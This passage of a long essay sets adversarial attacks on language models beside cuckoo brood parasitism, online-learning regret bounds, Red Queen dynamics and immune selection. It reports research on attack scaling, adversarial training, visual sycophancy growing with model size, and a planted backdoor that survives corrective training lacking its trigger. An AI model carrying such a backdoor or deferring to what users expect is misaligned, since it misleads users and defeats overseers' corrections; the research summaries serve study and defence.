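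Howe and colleagues found a clearer pattern in the amount of computing that attacks required. Attacks succeeded more often as the attacker used more computing, whatever the model's size, and larger models always took more computing to attack. Part of this increase comes from having to run a larger model in each trial. Attacks on larger models also needed more trials in one model family, but in the other, Qwen2.5, the number of trials was similar at every size.

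For blind selection, the number of trials usually matters more than the computation in each trial, because the target does that computation. A cuckoo's host, for example, supplies the energy for its own brain. If a larger brain uses more energy per response without increasing the number of variants that selection must try, the host spends the extra energy and gains no protection from it.

Larger models have a more useful advantage when they can learn from attacks. In adversarial training, researchers repeatedly attack a model and add the attacks to its training data. Howe and colleagues found that five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, although each round used more computing.

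Canale's preregistered reanalysis of these data quantifies the pattern but is not independent evidence. For spam detection, the number of training examples needed to reduce attack success to 10% fell in proportion to N^−0.42, where N is the number of parameters, while the computing needed rose in proportion to N^0.60. A model ten times larger would therefore need about 62% fewer examples but about four times as much computing.

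A target that learns from its own losses must lose to a variant once for each example it learns from. Canale's figures thus suggest that a larger model would suffer fewer losses before it corrected its policy, even if it began with just as many weaknesses. The exact numbers are uncertain because the large and small models followed different procedures, which may have distorted the estimates. Among the four smallest models, which all followed the same procedure, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether larger models needed more or less computing. The largest model Canale analysed had only 2.6 billion parameters.

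What a model learns also depends on the attacks used in its training. In Canale's reanalysis, models trained only on random alterations never reached the 10% target against a stronger, adaptive attack, whatever their size. Howe and colleagues found that training on a strong attack gave good protection against a weaker one. Large models kept most of their protection when the attack differed slightly from those in training, while small ones kept less. When the attack differed more, no model was reliably protected.

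At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, doubling both sides' computing favored attackers. This advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers suggest that defenders might eventually be favored instead if the trend continues. That would make exploitation harder for an attacker with limited resources, but it would not show that the weaknesses had disappeared. The forecast also extends well beyond the model sizes in the study.

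Greater size can also replace one weakness with another. Canale cites a preprint on models that answer questions about images. Between the versions with 7 and 72 billion parameters, the rate of "language shortcuts", in which a model relies on the wording of the question instead of the image, fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while "visual sycophancy", roughly a tendency to say what the user seems to expect about an image, rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. This may be because deferring to users requires inferring what they expect, which larger models do better. If so, the new weakness depends on an ability that the smaller model partly lacked, much as a display that varies over time works only on an animal that can follow it.

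Canale also tested how easily training removes a hidden error. He planted an unwanted response in models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so that each model gave it only when a particular trigger appeared. When the corrective training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the response. When the training omitted the trigger, the response survived in models of four of the five sizes.

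## What an agent gains by revising its heuristics

An agent that revises its own policy can correct only errors whose effects it detects, a limitation similar to that of Canale's corrective training. It must notice a loss, work out which of its responses caused the loss, and change that response without making it fail in the cases where it worked.

A bird with a cuckoo's egg in her nest can fail at any of these steps. *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age* (Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi, 1992) describes how a common cuckoo chick throws all the host's eggs or chicks out of the nest. The host then has one large, hungry chick and may see nothing wrong. If she notices that her own eggs are gone, she might blame a predator. And if she starts throwing out eggs that look unusual, some of them may be hers.

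Defences against cuckoos can also interfere with useful habits. In *Egg Retrieval as a Cognitive Indicator in Cuckoo Hosts*, Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2025) put eggs outside the nests of Daurian redstarts, which common cuckoos parasitize. The redstarts retrieved only 18.2% of the eggs from their own species and ignored 60.6%. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between retrieving eggs and rejecting foreign ones. Wariness of stray eggs keeps a redstart from bringing in a cuckoo's, but it may also lead her to abandon one of her own.

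### A guarantee for agents that revise

The strongest formal argument for revision comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that learn while they act. Suppose a reader follows one of N rules each day to choose which articles to open, such as favoring familiar authors or ignoring sensational headlines. Each rule has a daily loss between 0 and 1, where 1 means a completely wasted day. The reader doesn't know which rule will work best, and the writers may be trying to mislead her.

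She starts each rule with a weight of 1. Each day, she picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight. In the evening, she multiplies each rule's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number that determines how strongly she reacts to losses. Over time, she mostly picks the rules that lose less. This method is called multiplicative weights, or exponential weights.

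The reader's regret is her expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates a theorem from a 2006 book by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, which shows that this regret is at most ln N/η + ηT/8 after T days. If she knows T in advance, she can choose η to make this limit √((T/2) ln N).

For 10 rules and 10,000 days, the best η is about 0.043, so a rule that wastes a whole day loses about 4% of its weight. The reader's regret is then at most 107 units, which averages about 1% of the maximum daily loss. If the best rule loses 2,000 units in total, she can expect to lose no more than 2,107, even though she didn't know at the start which rule was best.

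The proof uses the sum of all the weights, which starts at N. On a day when the reader's expected loss is ℓ, the sum becomes at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value. If her expected losses over T days add up to L, the final sum is at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). But the final sum is at least the best rule's weight, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that rule's total loss. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives L − L* ≤ ln N/η + ηT/8.

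This proof doesn't depend on where the losses come from, provided that the writers finish the day's articles before the reader makes her random choice. The guarantee therefore holds whether the writers understand her, copy whatever worked last week or write at random. The limit also grows slowly with the number of rules she considers, rising only from 107 to 263 if she has a million rules instead of 10. If she doesn't know how long she will go on reading, she can reduce η over time. For that case, Chernov (2010) proves a limit of √(T ln N), or about 152 units for 10 rules, in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*.

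However, the guarantee is only that she will do nearly as well as the best rule on her list, so a weakness that all the rules share can still be exploited. If all 10 rules waste half of every day, she will too.

The reader also has to know how each rule would have done, including the ones she didn't use. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls the method's small regret "perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning", but notes that the learner observes every option's loss after each round. The reader could meet this condition by skimming the articles she skipped. A bird that keeps a strange egg never finds out what would have happened if she had rejected it.

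Other methods need only the loss from the option the agent chose, but they learn more slowly. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, cite a limit of √(7TN ln N) for one such method, EXP3. With 10 rules (N) and 10,000 days (T), this limit is about 1,270 units, nearly 12 times the limit for an agent that sees every option's loss.

### How the other side would have responded

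Regret compares the reader's choices with other choices the reader could have made about the same articles. But the writers might have produced different articles if their readers had behaved differently.

Suppose all of a website's readers use the same method to choose between two rules. The lenient rule is to open whatever looks most interesting, and the strict rule is to ignore sensational headlines. When most headlines are plain, readers lose 0.1 a day under the lenient rule and 0.2 under the strict rule, which makes them miss a few good articles. When most are sensational, readers lose 0.4 under the lenient rule and 0.5 under the strict rule, which leaves them almost nothing to open.

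The lenient rule does better by 0.1 every day, so readers who use multiplicative weights soon settle on it. But suppose sensational headlines spread when readers are lenient and die out when they are strict. Lenient readers will lose 0.4 a day in the long run, while strict readers would have lost 0.2. Over 10,000 days, the lenient readers lose about 2,000 units more than strict readers would have, although their regret is close to zero.

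Arora and colleagues call this larger difference policy regret. It is the agent's loss minus the loss it would have had by following the best alternative from the start, with the other side responding to that alternative. Ordinary regret is calculated as if the other side would have kept reacting to the agent's old rule even after the agent switched. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent that adapts.

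Arora and colleagues prove that no learning method can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of starting with action A. If it does, its opponent makes it lose one unit in every later round; otherwise it loses nothing. The agent's later actions don't affect its losses, so its ordinary regret is zero. Yet over 10,000 rounds it loses about 5,000 units on average, while an agent that always chose another action would lose nothing.

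An agent's early mistakes can have lasting effects, even though blind selection doesn't punish them deliberately. If lenient hosts let a cuckoo lineage evolve eggs that look almost exactly like their own, rejecting eggs more strictly later may not get rid of the lineage.

The agent can do better if its opponent responds only to the last few rounds. Arora and colleagues suggest keeping each choice for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory, then judging it by its average loss over the whole block. At the start of a block the opponent is still responding to the previous choice, but for the rest of the block it responds to the current one. The website's readers could discover the advantage of strictness this way if they all ignored sensational headlines for long enough to see the headlines change.

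This method needs a great deal of experience. For two rules and an opponent that remembers 10 rounds, combining the paper's formula with the limit for EXP3 gives an upper limit on policy regret of about 0.41 per round over 10,000 rounds, even with the best block length. Over a million rounds, the limit falls to about 0.09. An agent will often learn faster than these worst-case limits imply. The necessary block length depends on how quickly the population responds. An agent with foresight could predict the response instead of waiting for it.

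### Blue jays and evolving moths

Bond and Kamil (2002), in *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, studied what happens when prey evolve against predators that can learn. Four hand-reared blue jays searched computer screens for digital moths, small grey triangles on a speckled background. A jay that pecked a moth received a food pellet. A jay that found no moth pecked a green circle to start the next trial. Half of the trials contained no moth.

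The population had 200 moths, each of which appeared to one jay per day. A program then bred the next generation. An overlooked moth was 2.5 times as likely to become a parent as the average detected one, and among detected moths, the program slightly favoured those that had taken longer to find. It recombined the parents' digital genes and flipped each bit of the result with a probability of 0.003, which averages nearly three flips per moth. Bond and Kamil ran the experiment three times, for 100 generations each, with the same jays and starting population.

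By the last five generations, the moths' average camouflage score had risen by 29% and their diversity score by 95%. To find out how much of this was due to the jays, the researchers simulated two sets of 200 control lineages. In one set, the program chose parents at random. In the other, it favoured camouflaged moths as strongly as the jays had on average, but regardless of how common each pattern was. The moths hunted by jays ended up better camouflaged than those in the first set, and more varied but less well camouflaged than those in the second.

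The jays' way of searching explains the extra variety. A predator that has just found one kind of prey tends to look for the same features again, which biologists call hunting by searching image. The jays were more likely to miss a well-camouflaged moth if it looked unlike the last one they had found. Focusing on common patterns helped the jays find moths with those patterns, but it also meant that an unusual-looking moth could survive even if it was moderately visible.

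The jays seem to have gained from learning. Their average accuracy stayed almost constant during each run, even as the moths became harder to see, and it rose from one run to the next. This may be partly because they searched more carefully when moths were hard to find. But the experiment used only four birds and had no comparison group that couldn't learn, so it cannot show how far accuracy would have fallen without learning. Accuracy also rose and fell in a cycle of about 10 generations. Bond and Kamil suggest that the jays concentrated on certain features until selection made those features less common.

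In an earlier experiment, researchers introduced a new type of moth that was so distinctive and well camouflaged that the jays rarely found it, and it drove every other type to extinction. To a jay, a screen with an overlooked moth looked the same as an empty one, so the jays had no sign that they were missing food and little chance to learn what the new moths looked like.

### Learning to recognise a cuckoo's egg

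A host has a better chance of learning to reject cuckoo eggs, because she can compare them with her own. Lotem and colleagues studied great reed warblers in Nagano, Japan, where cuckoos parasitized about a fifth of the nests. The warblers rejected 39 of 65 cuckoo eggs, usually by throwing them out, and accepted the other 26. The researchers had placed 14 of the 65 eggs in the nests themselves.

Younger female great reed warblers accepted cuckoo eggs more often than older ones. Females often keep some juvenile tail feathers during their first breeding season. Of 19 females with these feathers, 13 accepted the cuckoo egg, compared with 9 of 30 without them. Lotem and colleagues infer that a female learns to recognise her own eggs when she first breeds. If she relied only on the first egg she laid, she might throw out later ones that looked slightly different. She therefore needs to see more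 of her eggs before she starts rejecting any, and until then she may accept a cuckoo's egg.

Age differences alone cannot prove that the warblers learned, since older birds may differ in other ways. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of experience more directly. The researchers put blue model eggs in the nests of 18 grey bushchats in Yunnan, China, and only one bird rejected the egg. Another 11 bushchats first received a white egg from a different species, and all of them rejected it. When these birds then received a blue model egg, six rejected it.

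The white egg did the bushchats little harm, since they removed it. But they may have learned from it that their nests were at risk, and so inspected the remaining eggs more closely. If so, they revised their policy before suffering a serious loss. Another possible explanation is that they received the blue egg later in incubation and so had longer to learn what their own eggs looked like. Too few birds accepted the white egg for Li and colleagues to separate these effects.

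A bird that learns to reject some foreign eggs may still accept others. *Coevolution in Action* reports that parrotbills rejected most parasite eggs whose colour contrasted strongly with their own, but accepted most of those below a certain level of contrast. A stricter threshold would catch more cuckoo eggs but increase the risk that hosts reject their own. Whatever threshold the hosts use, selection will favour cuckoos whose eggs fall just within it.

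### Why hosts feed cuckoo chicks

Some cuckoo hosts are very good at spotting foreign eggs, yet they feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own young and may be much larger than they are. Lotem's *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (1993) explains why learning to recognise chicks could do these birds more harm than good. If a female's first nest contains a cuckoo, it is soon the only chick she sees. She would learn to recognise it as her own kind, and might reject her own chicks in later years.

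In a simplified model, females that learn what chicks look like from their first brood reject their own chicks as often, on average, as they reject cuckoo chicks, however common cuckoos are. Suppose that each nest contains a cuckoo with probability p. With probability p, a female learns the wrong appearance and later rejects her own chicks in a fraction 1 − p of her nests. With probability 1 − p, she learns correctly and can later reject cuckoo chicks in a fraction p of her nests. Each kind of rejection therefore occurs in an average fraction p(1 − p) of later nests.

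Learning would therefore help her only if rejecting one cuckoo chick were worth more than raising a whole brood of her own. That is unlikely, because the chick has already destroyed her current brood, and rejecting it saves only the effort of feeding it and perhaps some time to nest again. In this situation, a bird with an excellent memory for chicks would do worse than one that fed any chick in her nest.

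Eggs are different from chicks because the host can see her own eggs beside the cuckoo's and can save them by removing the cuckoo's egg in time. Lotem's model also explains why hosts that reject parasitic chicks are mostly species whose own young grow up beside the parasite.

*Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* (Langmore, Hunt and Kilner) reports that some hosts do reject the chicks of cuckoo species whose young throw out their nestmates. *Nestling discrimination without recognition* (Grim, Kleven and Mikulica, 2003) proposes that hosts might manage this without learning what any chick looks like. For example, a parent could abandon a chick that needed feeding for longer than its own broods ever do. Lotem's argument counts against one way of revising the policy, but a simpler rule like this might avoid the problem.

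### When tolerating exploitation pays

An agent that understands it is being exploited may still be right to do nothing. *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit* notes that a host that rejects eggs may throw out her own by mistake, or damage them while removing the parasite's. Whether these risks are worth taking depends on how common parasites are.

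Suppose that a normal nest produces five chicks, and that a host who accepts a cuckoo egg raises none. If she correctly rejects it, she raises four, because the cuckoo removed one of her eggs when it laid its own. Suppose also that whenever she tries to reject an egg, she picks the wrong one with probability e. This mistake leaves her with four chicks if the nest has no cuckoo egg, and with none if it does, because the cuckoo egg stays in the nest.

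If cuckoos parasitize a fraction p of nests, a host who accepts every egg averages 5(1 − p) chicks. A host who tries to reject cuckoo eggs, and makes mistakes a fraction e of the time, averages 4p(1 − e) + (1 − p)(5 − e). Rejection is better only if e is below 4p/(1 + 3p), which is about 17% when cuckoos parasitize 5% of nests and 50% when they parasitize 20%.

Real hosts vary in roughly this way. Lotem and colleagues note that many hosts of cowbirds, another group of brood parasites, reject 80% to 100% of foreign eggs. Cowbirds usually parasitize more of their hosts' nests than cuckoos do, and their eggs look very different from the hosts', so rejecting foreign eggs is more useful and less risky for these hosts. Some cuckoo hosts normally reject fewer than 20% of well-matched eggs, but reject about half after seeing a cuckoo near the nest.

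Rejecting a foreign egg can also do more harm than good, even for a host that would easily recognise it. Krüger (2011), in *Brood parasitism selects for no defence in a cuckoo host*, studied Cape bulbuls in South Africa, which accept the eggs of Jacobin cuckoos. National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race, or when evolution goes “meh”* describes the cuckoo's egg as white and twice the size of the bulbul's speckled ones. Cuckoos lay in about one nest in five, and a bulbul's chance of raising at least one chick falls from 73% to 19% with a cuckoo in the nest.

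A bulbul cannot lift a cuckoo's egg or break its thick shell, so her only defence is to abandon the nest and build another. But predators attack about 20% of nests in August and about 90% in December. The risk from cuckoos also rises, from almost zero in August to about 40% by November. A nest built in December has only about a 10% chance of escaping predators, already lower than the average chance of success with a cuckoo in the nest. Some cuckoo eggs also fail to hatch or arrive too late to do much harm, so a bulbul that left immediately might abandon a healthy clutch. Krüger put 12 years of observations into a mathematical model and found that accepting the egg was always better than leaving.

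The bulbuls do attack adult cuckoos that come near their nests, and National Geographic suggests that these attacks may be one reason cuckoos time their laying so badly. An agent can tolerate exploitation at a stage where correcting it has serious drawbacks and still try to prevent it earlier.

Cuckoos may also adapt to hosts that abandon parasitized nests. *Nest desertion as an anti-parasitism strategy in hosts* reports that desertion selects for cuckoos that lay later. Amotz Zahavi suggested in 1979 that cuckoos retaliate when a host removes their egg, returning to destroy what remains in the nest. Later observations of the Nagano warblers found no evidence of this. If cuckoos did retaliate, a host that judged rejection only by the eggs it saved at first would underestimate the harm, as the lenient readers did with sensational headlines.

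Tolerating exploitation can also cause harm later. Suppose a host makes mistakes 30% of the time. She should accept foreign eggs when cuckoos parasitize 5% of nests, but if widespread acceptance allows that figure to rise to 20%, she should start rejecting them. An agent that tolerates exploitation should therefore keep checking how much it loses, and reconsider if the loss grows or a less burdensome defence becomes available.

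An uncorrected error can also easily be mistaken for wise tolerance. Biologists have often attributed a host's acceptance of strange eggs to evolutionary lag, meaning that the host has not yet had time to evolve a defence. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* considers both explanations and notes that other hosts, such as the Cape robin, also accept eggs that look unlike their own. The argument for tolerance is strongest for the bulbuls, because Krüger measured the risks of abandoning a nest. Without such measurements, acceptance is consistent with either explanation.

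These studies compare birds that differ in experience or in what they stand to lose, so they cannot show whether more intelligent hosts reject more eggs. *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection* found that neither personality nor the seasonal risk of parasitism explained which azure-winged magpies rejected eggs. Personality is not a measure of intelligence, so this result provides little evidence on whether more intelligent hosts are safer.

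### Newcomers

Even if every host learned perfectly from experience, cuckoos could still exploit inexperienced hosts. In Nagano, Lotem and colleagues recorded the feathers and response of 49 females. Of the 19 with juvenile feathers, 13 accepted a cuckoo egg, compared with 9 of the other 30. The researchers suggest that cuckoos can persist indefinitely by exploiting these inexperienced birds, even where most hosts eventually learn to reject cuckoo eggs.

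If half the breeding females each year were newcomers, and females with and without experience accepted cuckoo eggs at the rates found in Nagano, hosts would accept about 49% of cuckoo eggs. If experienced females made no mistakes, the figure would fall only to about 34%. A female that sees a cuckoo egg while she is learning might also accept similar eggs for the rest of her life.

Experienced birds cannot solve this problem by learning better, because their knowledge dies with them. Newcomers would be safer if they could learn from fewer eggs, inherit a useful rule or be taught by others. People can protect beginners by teaching them, as Go players can by warning beginners about the trap that defeated KataGo.

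## Relative speed, population size and what each side stands to lose

A warning of this kind can spread within a day. A bird species that has to evolve its defences may need many generations to make a similar correction, while cuckoos keep evolving too. The hosts' safety then depends on how quickly each side changes, as well as how accurate the hosts are at any one time.

Biologists call this Red Queen dynamics. Each side must keep adapting to the other to hold its position. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen introduced the metaphor in 1973, although he was trying to explain a pattern in the fossil record.

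Van Valen wanted to show that a group of organisms becomes more likely to die out as it ages (Zliobaite 2017, *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen’s Hypothesis*). He found instead that age made no difference. His data covered the durations of 25,000 taxonomic groups (Digital Atlas of Ancient Life, *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*). He later wrote in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* that the probability of extinction was roughly constant among organisms with similar ways of life, though it varied from one kind of organism to another. He explained this by arguing that the struggle between living things continually worsens the environment for each of them (Vermeij and Roopnarine 2013). A species that improves gains no lasting safety, because its competitors and enemies improve too.

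This claim about extinction may not hold everywhere. Nautilus reports that University of Zurich researchers rejected it for sharks and rays after modelling data from 20,000 fossils.

The later claim about hosts and parasites doesn't depend on it. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) points out that the idea changed when population geneticists took it up, because Van Valen had thought of fitness in terms of extinction. In the geneticists' version, which is the one relevant to exploitation, parasites evolve to infect the most common type of host, that type declines, and the parasites then adapt to the next common type. Types of host can rise and fall this way without any species dying out.

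### A simple race

Suppose a population produces N new variants in each generation, each with a probability p of being able to exploit a weakness in the target's policy, and the target revises that policy every R generations. Between two revisions, the population will produce an average of N × p × R successful variants. If N is 1,000,000, p is one in 100 million and R is 50, the average is 0.5, and the chance of at least one successful variant is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%.

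The target could reduce this chance to 1% in three ways. It could become 50 times as accurate, so that only one variant in five billion hits an opening. It could revise its policy every generation. Or it could shrink the opposing population until it produced only 20,000 variants per generation. Each change lowers the average number of hits to 0.01. A target that often revises a mediocre policy can therefore be as safe as one that seldom revises a far more accurate policy. Growth in the opposing population can also easily cancel a gain in accuracy. If the target becomes ten times as accurate while the opposing population grows tenfold, the chance of a hit is still 39%.

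Unlike the other two remedies, frequent revision limits how long each opening lasts without reducing how many the variants find. Suppose each revision closes any opening that the variants have found but leaves the policy with as many openings as before, much as the reactors in the Game of Presence corrected one response while others drifted. Over 5,000 generations, the variants will average 50 hits however often the target revises. They will be exploiting it about 21% of the time if it revises every 50 generations, and 0.5% of the time if it revises every generation. Frequent revision therefore greatly helps a host that loses one brood at a time. It does not help a target that a single hit would destroy, which needs greater accuracy or a smaller opposing population.

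The model also treats a hit as an immediate success, but a new variant needs time to spread. One that leaves 10% more offspring than its rivals would average about 117 copies after 50 generations and take about 145 generations to reach a million. Many such variants die out by chance within a few generations. A variant with a 60% advantage, like the manipulative actor in the Game of Presence, would reach a million in about 30 generations. Frequent revision therefore protects better against variants with a small advantage than the formula implies, because it can close an opening before they have gained much from it.

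Other omissions make the target look safer than it is. The formula treats variants as independent attempts, but selection often builds a trap from partial successes, so p can rise as the search goes on. A revision can also introduce a worse weakness than the one it fixes.

Not every evolutionary arms race continues indefinitely. *Red Queens and ESS* found endless change in its models only when traits had no limits. When traits were limited or correlated with one another, the two sides settled into a stable state that no mutant could improve on. There is a limit to how distinctive a host's eggs can become, so some contests with cuckoos may end this way.

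Where traits had limits or were correlated, the two sides settled into a stable state that no mutant could improve on. There is a limit to how distinctive a host's eggs can become, so some contests with cuckoos may end this way.

The formula also measures time in the variants' generations, which may be far shorter than the target's. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, so more than 650,000 bacterial generations could fit into a human generation of 25 years. If people could revise their defences only by evolving, the bacteria in the example would average over 6,500 hits per human generation.

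### Fast selection inside a slow-breeding host

Humans and other vertebrates can keep pace with bacteria because their bodies run a fast selection process on B cells, the white blood cells that produce antibodies. Each new B cell assembles its receptor from a random combination of gene segments, so the body has millions of different receptors before it meets a particular microbe. A few happen to fit that microbe, though usually not very well.

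The B cells whose receptors fit the microbe start to multiply. In the lymph nodes and spleen, the receptor genes of their descendants mutate at roughly a million times the usual rate. Cells that bind the microbe more tightly capture more of it, and so receive more of the survival signals that other immune cells provide. Most of the rest die. The survivors divide and mutate again, and can go through dozens of rounds in a few weeks. Immunologists call this affinity maturation. Some of the successful cells become long-lived memory cells, which respond faster if the same microbe returns.

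This process reduces R from a human generation to days or weeks. It is as blind as the evolution of the microbe, since mutations arise whether or not they will help. It is fast partly because every cell gets a graded test of how well it binds, whereas natural selection among whole animals takes effect only when some of them die or fail to breed. Lively and Apanius (1995), in *Genetic diversity in host-parasite interactions*, discuss such responses alongside sexual reproduction, which can also help a host population by varying the defences of its young.

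The protection has limits. The host has to survive while its antibodies improve, and some microbes change their surfaces before the process finishes. A mutation may also produce a receptor that binds the body's own tissues, much as a bird may throw out her own egg, so the body needs ways to remove or silence cells that carry it. A mother passes some antibodies to her young, but these soon disappear, and each child has to build its own defences.

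Reasoning, like the selection of B cells in the immune system, can shorten the time between revisions. A person who thinks of ten replies to a salesman and rejects nine has tested all ten without losing any money. But the value of these tests depends on how accurately the person imagines the salesman. B cells are tested against pieces of the actual microbe, whereas the person may not imagine the trick that the real salesman uses.

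### Who has more to lose

How quickly each side improves also depends on what it loses by falling behind. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs proposed that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weaker selection, which they called the life-dinner principle. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal, so selection should favour speed more strongly in rabbits than in foxes.

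Unlike a predator, a parasite usually has more to lose than its victim. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* explains that a parasite that loses to its host generally dies, while a host that loses generally only reproduces less successfully. If a warbler rejects a cuckoo's egg, the cuckoo inside dies, but a warbler that raises a cuckoo may breed successfully the next year.

McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, question whether unequal stakes in one encounter lead to unequal selection. They contrast the life-dinner principle with another of Dawkins's ideas, the rare-enemy principle, which holds that abundant prey evolve little in response to a rare predator. If foxes are rare, for example, most rabbits may never meet one, even though every fox has to catch rabbits.

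Their first model compares how much longer a predator or a prey animal would live if it were slightly better at hunting or escaping. Suppose each predator catches five prey a year, and there are 100 prey for each predator. Predators then kill prey at a rate of 0.05 per animal per year. If other causes kill prey at a rate of 0.5 per animal per year, predation accounts for about 9% of prey deaths, and a prey animal that cut its risk of capture by a tenth would live only about 0.9% longer. If starvation causes a third of predator deaths, a predator that caught a tenth more prey would live about 3% longer. Selection would therefore be more than three times as strong on the predator, even though no single failed hunt kills it.

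With only ten prey for each predator, predation would cause half of all prey deaths, and selection would be stronger on the prey. In this model, selection is stronger on the side where encounters between predators and prey cause a larger share of deaths. If these encounters caused all deaths on both sides, selection would be equally strong on both, however well predators could survive a missed meal.

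McLean and colleagues' second model lets running speeds evolve. When predators are rare enough, they become faster than their prey, and in some cases almost every attack succeeds. Prey never gain an equally complete advantage, because repeated failure strengthens selection on predators. Selection on both sides weakens when one side is far ahead. If the average predator is four standard deviations faster than the average prey, a small increase in the prey's speed improves their chance of escape only about 2% as much as it would if the two were equally fast. A target that falls far behind may therefore gain almost nothing from small improvements.

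McLean and colleagues also review earlier criticisms of the life-dinner principle. Strong selection on prey may use up the inherited variation that further evolution needs. Better defences may make prey more numerous, so that predators meet them more often and lose little. Predators may also abandon attacks to avoid injury, so a low success rate would not show that prey are winning. Evidence from food webs suggests that traits for finding food typically evolve faster than traits for avoiding predators, contrary to a simple reading of the principle. The two models are also limited because they hold population sizes constant and give speed no drawbacks.

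For predators and prey, the two principles favour opposite sides, but for cuckoos and hosts, both can favour the exploiter. Suppose cuckoos parasitize 5% of nests in the earlier example, where a nest normally produces five chicks. A host that accepts every egg averages 4.75 chicks, and one that rejects cuckoo eggs without error averages 4.95, only about 4% more. But if hosts reject half of all cuckoo eggs, a cuckoo whose eggs escape detection will leave twice as many young as the others. If cuckoos parasitize 20% of nests, the advantage of rejecting without error rises to 20%, so as a successful exploiter spreads, it strengthens selection for defences against it.

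Similar asymmetries can affect people who can revise their habits by reasoning. A reader who loses a few minutes a week to misleading headlines has little reason to study how they work, while a headline writer's job may depend on them. The reader could be much more intelligent than the writer and still give the matter less thought. Stakes matter because they affect how fast each side improves. Speed seems to be an advantage in conflicts, but in some cooperative relationships the slower-evolving side can gain more, which is known as the Red King effect.

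### When many targets share a policy

A variant that exploits a weakness gains more when many targets share it. Suppose each parasite produces five offspring that reach new hosts, and each lineage can infect only one type of host. If all hosts are that type, the parasites will at first multiply fivefold each generation. If there are ten equally common types, only one offspring in ten will reach a host it can infect. Each parasite will leave half a successor on average, and the lineage will die out. Variety can therefore protect the hosts even if no individual host has better defences.

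The New Zealand freshwater snail *Potamopyrgus antipodarum* provides a natural test. Some females produce clones of themselves, while other snails reproduce sexually. The most common parasite in lake populations is the flatworm *Microphallus*, which sterilises the snails it infects (*Exposure to parasites increases promiscuity in a freshwater snail*). In *Host-Parasite Coevolution*, Dybdahl and Lively followed the clones in one population for five years. Each summer, they compared each clone's share of all the snails with its share of the infected ones.

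When a clone became more common from one year to the next, its share of infections tended to rise a year later. The two changes did not correlate within the same year, although they would have if the parasitic worms had infected clones in proportion to their numbers. Such a lag would occur if the worms needed time to adapt to a clone after it became common.

Dybdahl and Lively also exposed snails to the parasite in the laboratory. Forty clones that had been rare throughout the five years were significantly harder to infect than the four common ones. In a later experiment, Koskella and Lively let snails and parasites evolve together (*Evidence for Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection During Experimental Coevolution of a Freshwater Snail*, 2009). The snail genotype that was most common at the start declined only when parasites were present. It also became easier for the coevolving parasites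 to infect, which suggests that they had adapted to it.

A rare snail clone may avoid parasites only because it is rare. If every snail belonged to it, selection would favour parasites that could infect it. Similarly, if a variant has to match an intelligent agent's policy closely to exploit it, an ordinary policy that few agents share may be safer than a more accurate one that everyone uses.

Research on other species is more mixed. *Evidence for persistent multilocus genotypes of Biomphalaria pfeifferi in a natural population* found infections in 52.4% of Kenyan snails whose genotype appeared more than once in the sample, compared with 19.3% of those with a unique genotype. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that parasites had adapted to the common genotypes, because snails that live longer also have more time to become infected.

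Studies of gibel carp, which also have clonal and sexual forms, have produced conflicting results. *Trematode Diplostomum pseudospathaceum inducing differential immune gene expression* reports more parasites in clonal fish than in sexual ones. But Pakosta, Vetešník and Šimková (2018), in *A Long Temporal Study of Parasitism in Asexual-Sexual Populations of Carassius gibelio*, followed both forms for four years and found that similar proportions of each were infected.

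A second enemy can also disrupt the pattern. Auld, Hall and Duffy (2012), in *Epidemiology of a Daphnia-Multiparasite System and Its Implications for the Red Queen*, studied water fleas whose risk of infection by a bacterium depended on the exact combination of host and bacterial genotypes. A yeast that was more common than the bacterium also infected the water fleas. Resistance to one did not predict resistance to the other, so selection by the yeast could favour water fleas that the bacterium infects easily. Similarly, a rare policy protects an agent only against variants that have adapted to common policies.

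### Programs evolved against their predecessors

A variant that has to succeed against many different targets may evolve a more general method than one that faces a single target. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested this idea in *Digital Red Queen* (2026) using Core War, a programming game from 1984. Short programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, which runs one instruction from each program in turn. A program can crash its rivals by overwriting their instructions, and the last program running wins.

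The process that produced these programs was only partly blind, because a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new programs and proposed changes to existing ones. The model received an explanation of the game and a request for changes that might improve a program, but no battle results. It therefore contributed general knowledge of programming, while the battles determined which variants survived. Random changes would usually have produced a program that didn't work, so in terms of the race, the model raised p by proposing fewer useless variants. In preliminary tests, larger models did not perform significantly better.

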